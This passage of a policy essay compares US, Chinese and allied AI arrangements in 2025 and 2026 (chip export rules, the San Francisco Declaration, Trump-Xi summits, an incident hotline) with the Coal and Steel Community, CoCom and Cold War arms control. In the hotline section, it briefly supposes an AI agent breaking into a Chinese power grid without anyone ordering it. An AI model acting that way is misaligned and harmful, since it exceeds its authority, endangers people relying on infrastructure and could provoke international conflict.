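In November the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a broader pact on economic security. Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the 15th: the seven founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed to protect sensitive technology, including materials, components and know-how as well as finished goods, and infrastructure such as ports, power networks and communications.

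The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of each country's own rules against "undue access, influence or control". They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure hubs, and security and resilience. Helberg said that chip designs, the machines that make the chips and the ports that ship them may all be in different countries, and that members now accept their security as a shared responsibility.

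No EU country was among the ten. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported three objections a few days before the signing: the definitions were vague, the text clashed with European terminology on superintelligence, and it might limit the EU's freedom to make its own rules. The terminology matters because the US administration has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI since September 2026. A European government that signed would be applying that term to ordinary software and the factories that supply it, while its own law refers only to AI.

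The vague definitions could matter more. If "sensitive technology" covers any input to AI, an ally could later cite the declaration to press the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing older machines in China. France has objected to Pax Silica as a whole and did not join. French critics called it an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026). That article appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, which had its own reasons to repeat the phrase, but it took the quotation from Euronews.

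Despite these worries, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the Commission were all expected to sign within days, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report based on the *Financial Times*. The declaration is easier to sign because it requires so little. The same report notes that the declaration contains no common list of controlled technology and no binding limits on exports to China.

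### Community or export-control club?

Pax Silica, like the Community, covers the materials and factories behind a strategic industry and has members with different things to offer. Australia has minerals, the Gulf states have energy and capital, and Japan and the Netherlands make equipment for chip factories. A disruption in one country would hurt the others, which gives them some reason to protect each other's supplies.

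The Western export controls of the Cold War are a closer match in purpose. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from communist states. CoCom had no treaty, but its members agreed on common lists of goods, and every member had to consent to an exception. Each government enforced the lists itself, and enforcement sometimes failed. In the 1980s, for example, a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers.

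| | The Community | CoCom | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty | Informal agreement | Non-binding declarations |
| Decisions | High Authority, by majority | Unanimous | Each government for itself |
| Common list of controlled exports | None | Yes | None so far |
| Common money | Levy on production | None for industry | American fund, announced |
| Position of the United States | Outside, as protector | Leading member | Leading member and main supplier |

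By these measures, Pax Silica is looser than either the Community or CoCom. It has no authority like the Community's, and it lacks the common list that made CoCom effective. Its membership is less exclusive too, since Singapore and Kazakhstan also belong to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. If the working groups produced a shared list of sensitive technologies and members began to refuse exports based on it, Pax Silica would become very like CoCom. No member, least of all the United States, has offered to let a common body overrule it, so nothing in Pax Silica's present design would turn it into a Community.

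In the 1950s, all six members of the Coal and Steel Community also belonged to CoCom, so they shared control of steel among themselves while helping the United States deny technology to the Soviet Union. Four of EFAI's seven founding states, Finland, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, are in a similar position today because they also belong to Pax Silica. But EFAI is meant to reduce Europe's reliance on American as well as Chinese providers, whereas the Community did not aim to make its members less dependent on the United States.

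### Pooling in order to compete

European leaders mostly explain these projects as necessary to keep up with other powers. When von der Leyen presented InvestAI, she said that "the AI race is far from over" and that global leadership was "still up for grabs". On the day EFAI began, the Élysée published its *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026). Eight European groups, among them Mistral, Airbus and BMW, agreed in Paris to collaborate in order to "win the AI race", according to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026). The hope is that their projects could be worth up to €150 billion a year.

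Schuman, by contrast, offered to share coal and steel production with Germany, the country France feared. The founders of EFAI already trust each other, so their laboratory requires little new trust and is unlikely to create much.

Competition also played a part in 1950, and a common rival can help a group stay together. Fear of falling behind has probably persuaded European finance ministers to spend more on computing than an appeal to friendship would have. That fear also limits what they are willing to share. Airbus and BMW can work together on industrial AI because they sell different things. Two car makers, or two governments that each want the gigafactory, have less reason to cooperate.

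To outsiders, this kind of integration can look like preparation for a contest, as the Schuman Plan did to East Germany. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, China's foreign ministry said that AI was the common property of humanity and that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles around it. Beijing has an obvious interest in saying so, since the group is meant to reduce its influence. But its reaction also fits the security dilemma, because an alliance that protects its members' supplies makes China's less secure.

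## The United States and China in 2025 and 2026

The United States and China fear each other, so their conduct is a harder test of both analogies than that of European governments, which share computers with countries they do not fear. On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, where Xi called for AI to stay under human control. On the same day, an American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of AI chips in data centres around the world took effect.

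In a repeat of the nuclear arms race, the United States and China would each build up in response to the other, hide its best work and deny the other what it needs. If they followed the coal and steel community instead, they would produce something together under common rules and accept some dependence on each other. Arms control would be a third pattern, with separate programmes and agreed limits that each side could check. Talks and hotlines are weak evidence of which pattern holds, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline while their arsenals were still growing.

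### Selling and withholding chips

The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier limits. The administration reversed this decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a 25 percent share.

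The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, explained the July decision on television by saying he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening as a sign that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. That reading is fair if the race is for superintelligence, but selling chips is consistent with a race for the world market.

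US policy changed direction again in November 2026. Chinese companies had been able to rent chips abroad that they could not buy. Under a new rule, described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

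The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 or H200 counts for about 15,800, so a data centre could serve Chinese companies with roughly 760 such chips before the licence requirement applied. Those chips could run models for many customers but are far too few to train a frontier model. Linked data centres count as one, which stops a company from spreading a large training run over many small sites.

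The rule also affects America's partners. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company, because Washington fears that chips will be diverted from there to China. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, the date on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the new restrictions. ("Super intelligence" here is the administration's name for ordinary AI.)

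The bureau belongs to the Commerce Department, but according to its announcement the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly disagreed with Lutnick over chips. The reversals since 2025 therefore probably resulted partly from a dispute inside the administration over whether to sell chips to China, as well as from anything China did.

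The rule formally removes most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including an export control on the weights of advanced models. The government had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Removing the control points away from an arms race, because a government that saw the weights as equivalent to a bomb design would be unlikely to stop restricting their export. American companies still keep the weights of their best models secret for commercial reasons.

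### China's own chips

Beijing has responded to the controls by trying to do without American chips. In May 2024 it set up a third state fund for the chip industry, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. When Trump opened the way for H200 sales to China, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that there had been a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind".

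This is close to the security dilemma. The American controls were meant to make the United States safer, but they gave China a reason to build an industry that Washington will find harder to control. It is also nearly the reverse of Schuman's plan for France and Germany to depend on each other, since Lutnick wanted China to depend on the United States and China does not want to depend on anyone.

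The two countries depend on each other, because American industry needs Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. China restricted their export in 2025, and Trump and Xi agreed that October to a truce that suspended some of both sides' restrictions. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the truce now runs until 10 January 2027. This is some evidence for the modest version of Schuman's argument, that dependence makes a conflict too damaging to pursue. But no common authority manages this dependence, and both governments are trying to reduce it. Bessent says the United States does not want to decouple from China, only to "de-risk".

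### Spending and military programmes

American companies are spending far more on AI than Chinese ones. Early in 2026, Amazon expected to invest $200 billion that year, Alphabet, which owns Google, $175–185 billion, and Meta $115–135 billion. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, had promised at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, an amount Amazon would spend in a little over three months.

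These figures are weak evidence of an arms race between states. The American companies are mostly responding to each other and to their customers, and they would probably build many of the same data centres if China had no AI industry. Chinese companies are not matching them, though the reason may be a shortage of chips more than a lack of ambition.

The arms race comparison fits military AI better. The Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year. China publishes no comparable figure, but its government wrote in a 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists possible gains for both armed forces, including faster intelligence analysis, help in choosing targets, and autonomous vehicles. Some of these tools have been used in recent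 fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East.

Each side can see the other preparing to use them and has a reason to prepare too. But without figures for Chinese spending, outsiders can't show that one country's purchases are driving the other's. The American budget might have grown for other reasons, such as the success of cheap drones in Ukraine.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China clearly wants strong AI, but there is little public evidence that its government is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States.

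Some Chinese companies do have that aim. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described AGI as a starting point and set out a path from there to superintelligence. Lonergan also points to the call in China's latest five-year plan to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology". In May Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported on a White House memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, alleged that Chinese groups were stealing American companies' best models on an "industrial" scale.

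None of this shows that the Chinese state is racing. Wu was speaking for a company that competes with American firms and talks much as they do. The phrase "commanding heights" refers to all of science and technology. If the accusations of theft are right, Chinese developers want to catch up cheaply, and they would want that whether they were aiming for superintelligence or for a good product to sell to factories.

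However, China's public plans concentrate on spreading AI through the economy, and the state has not gathered the country's computing power in one place. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. A hidden programme is possible, but a large one would need many chips, and China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Leading Chinese developers also publish the weights of very strong models, which a government would be unlikely to allow if it thought the models were close to a decisive weapon.

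The weak orders for the H200 are harder to interpret. Beijing may feel little urgency, or it may be accepting slower progress now to build up its own chipmakers, which would make sense in a long race. Chinese companies also may not have needed the H200, because they could get better chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad. The November rule will help distinguish between these explanations. If it closes off renting and H200 orders then rise sharply, the earlier orders were weak because companies had better alternatives, not because Beijing felt little urgency.

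For now the evidence fits a China that is catching up and trying to reduce its dependence on American suppliers. American officials speak much more openly of a race. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

### Three meetings in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first American president to do so since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that the two countries would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and no change in the underlying competition. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful and thought the meeting had brought AI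 into a more pragmatic framework for talks. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* expressed uncertainty about how much the new channels for dialogue would achieve.

On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents that affect national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the talks left out chip export controls. Leaving them out made agreement easier, but it also removed the subject on which the two sides had the most concessions to trade.

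Xi came to Washington that week. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he told Trump that the two countries might compete in AI but could "cooperate even more", and that they should draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other (*President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026). The governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

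*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements side by side. They match almost word for word, but the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". According to CBS News, the White House had said that the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The difference is trivial, but it is a reason to be careful with one government's account of what the other accepted.

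The third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, lasted about an hour. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese account, the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), records Xi's wish for the two countries to prevent AI's security risks and keep it "always under human control", but does not mention military decisions. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, not for AI in particular.

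| Subject | Common ground in published statements | Officials' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on AI | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with a session due in November | Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release |
| Incidents | A communication channel | Bessent described direct alerts about serious incidents |
| Human control | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, from November 2024 | Bessent: no major military operation without a human |
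| Limits on developing AI | None | Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails, so as to preserve the American lead |

The accounts of Bessent's hopes for the dialogue and of Trump's reluctance come from *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on a speech Bessent gave nine days before the Shenzhen meeting.

### What the promise about human involvement covers

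The promise on military AI would be the most important of these results if both governments confirmed it. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version also covers conventional war.

But Bessent described it in two ways, speaking first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The second version would let a drone choose its own target as long as a person had ordered the operation, which the first would not allow. A human can also be "involved" by approving a computer's recommendation in a few seconds, with no real chance to examine it.

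Neither side could easily check whether the other was keeping the promise. A drone that waits for human approval looks the same as one that does not, and an army could remove the requirement with a software update. The promise may still influence what generals plan and buy, since an officer who wants a fully autonomous system would have to explain how it is consistent with what the president said. This benefit is modest and depends on the president having made the promise publicly.

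### A hotline without limits

Lonergan argues that the September agreement is not arms control, because it restrains neither country's AI and has no means of verification or enforcement. She classifies the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental war. By that standard, Washington and Beijing are roughly where Washington and Moscow were in 1963. The superpowers did not limit their main weapons until 1972, when they were near parity.

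An incident channel could still be useful. Suppose an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid without anyone ordering it to. Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government. A quick call explaining what had happened, with technical details that engineers could confirm, might prevent retaliation. But a government that had ordered the attack could use the same call as an excuse, so the call's value would depend on the evidence that came with it. A company might also be slow to tell its own government, which could not warn anyone else until it knew.

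The announcements do not define "incident" or require either government to report one. A government that reports a serious failure reveals a weakness in its AI and possibly how far its developers have progressed. Khrushchev had a similar reason to keep inspectors away, since they would have discovered that missiles he claimed to have did not exist. The two governments would find it easiest to report incidents the other side had already noticed, and a channel would mostly save time in those cases.

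Still, both governments have some reason to use it. Lonergan notes that China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. Beijing also worries that AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule, a concern Washington does not share. The two sides therefore agree that some incidents would be dangerous, but may have different ones in mind.

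### Wider agreements

The Trump administration has rejected a global authority for AI. In September 2025 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. China speaks more warmly of international bodies, but it mostly asks for coordination. The day before he met Trump in Shenzhen, Xi called on Asia-Pacific economies to deepen their coordination on AI (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). China has not offered to let an outside body overrule its own regulators either.

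Two other initiatives from late November would also leave governments in control. On the 21st, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), governments have not decided whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has resisted binding rules too. Even a strong treaty would be a form of arms control rather than integration.

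On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue while it chairs the G20 in 2027. According to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. The independent checks could matter a great deal if governments had to accept foreign assessors, but very little if each country appointed its own. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could include both, but it would not place their laboratories or chips under a common authority.

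### Has anything been integrated?

The United States and China have not integrated their AI efforts in any way. They share no laboratory or computing power, and no common body can give orders to companies in either country. If they exchange methods for testing models, as Bessent expects, that will be cooperation rather than integration, because each country will decide for itself what to do with the results.

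The new Board of Trade is the closest thing the two countries have to a joint economic institution. It is meant to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of imports on each side, mainly farm products and consumer goods. The two governments chose these goods because they are not strategic, whereas Schuman began with coal and steel because they were. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that starting with something easy, such as farm trade, could build trust for harder subjects. This is a version of the spillover argument, but trust built through trade in soybeans would have to extend to AI chips. Even among the six members of the Coal and Steel Community, spillover worked much less well than its supporters had hoped.

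The relationship looks more like the nuclear rivalry of the early 1960s than the European Coal and Steel Community, with denial of technology, growing military programmes and a new hotline. But the United States sells China some of the chips it needs, and neither government has made its leading developers work in secret. The relationship also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "as long as you and I are in charge", the two countries would never have a problem. The Community's six founders, by contrast, signed a fifty-year treaty so that their agreement would not depend on particular leaders.
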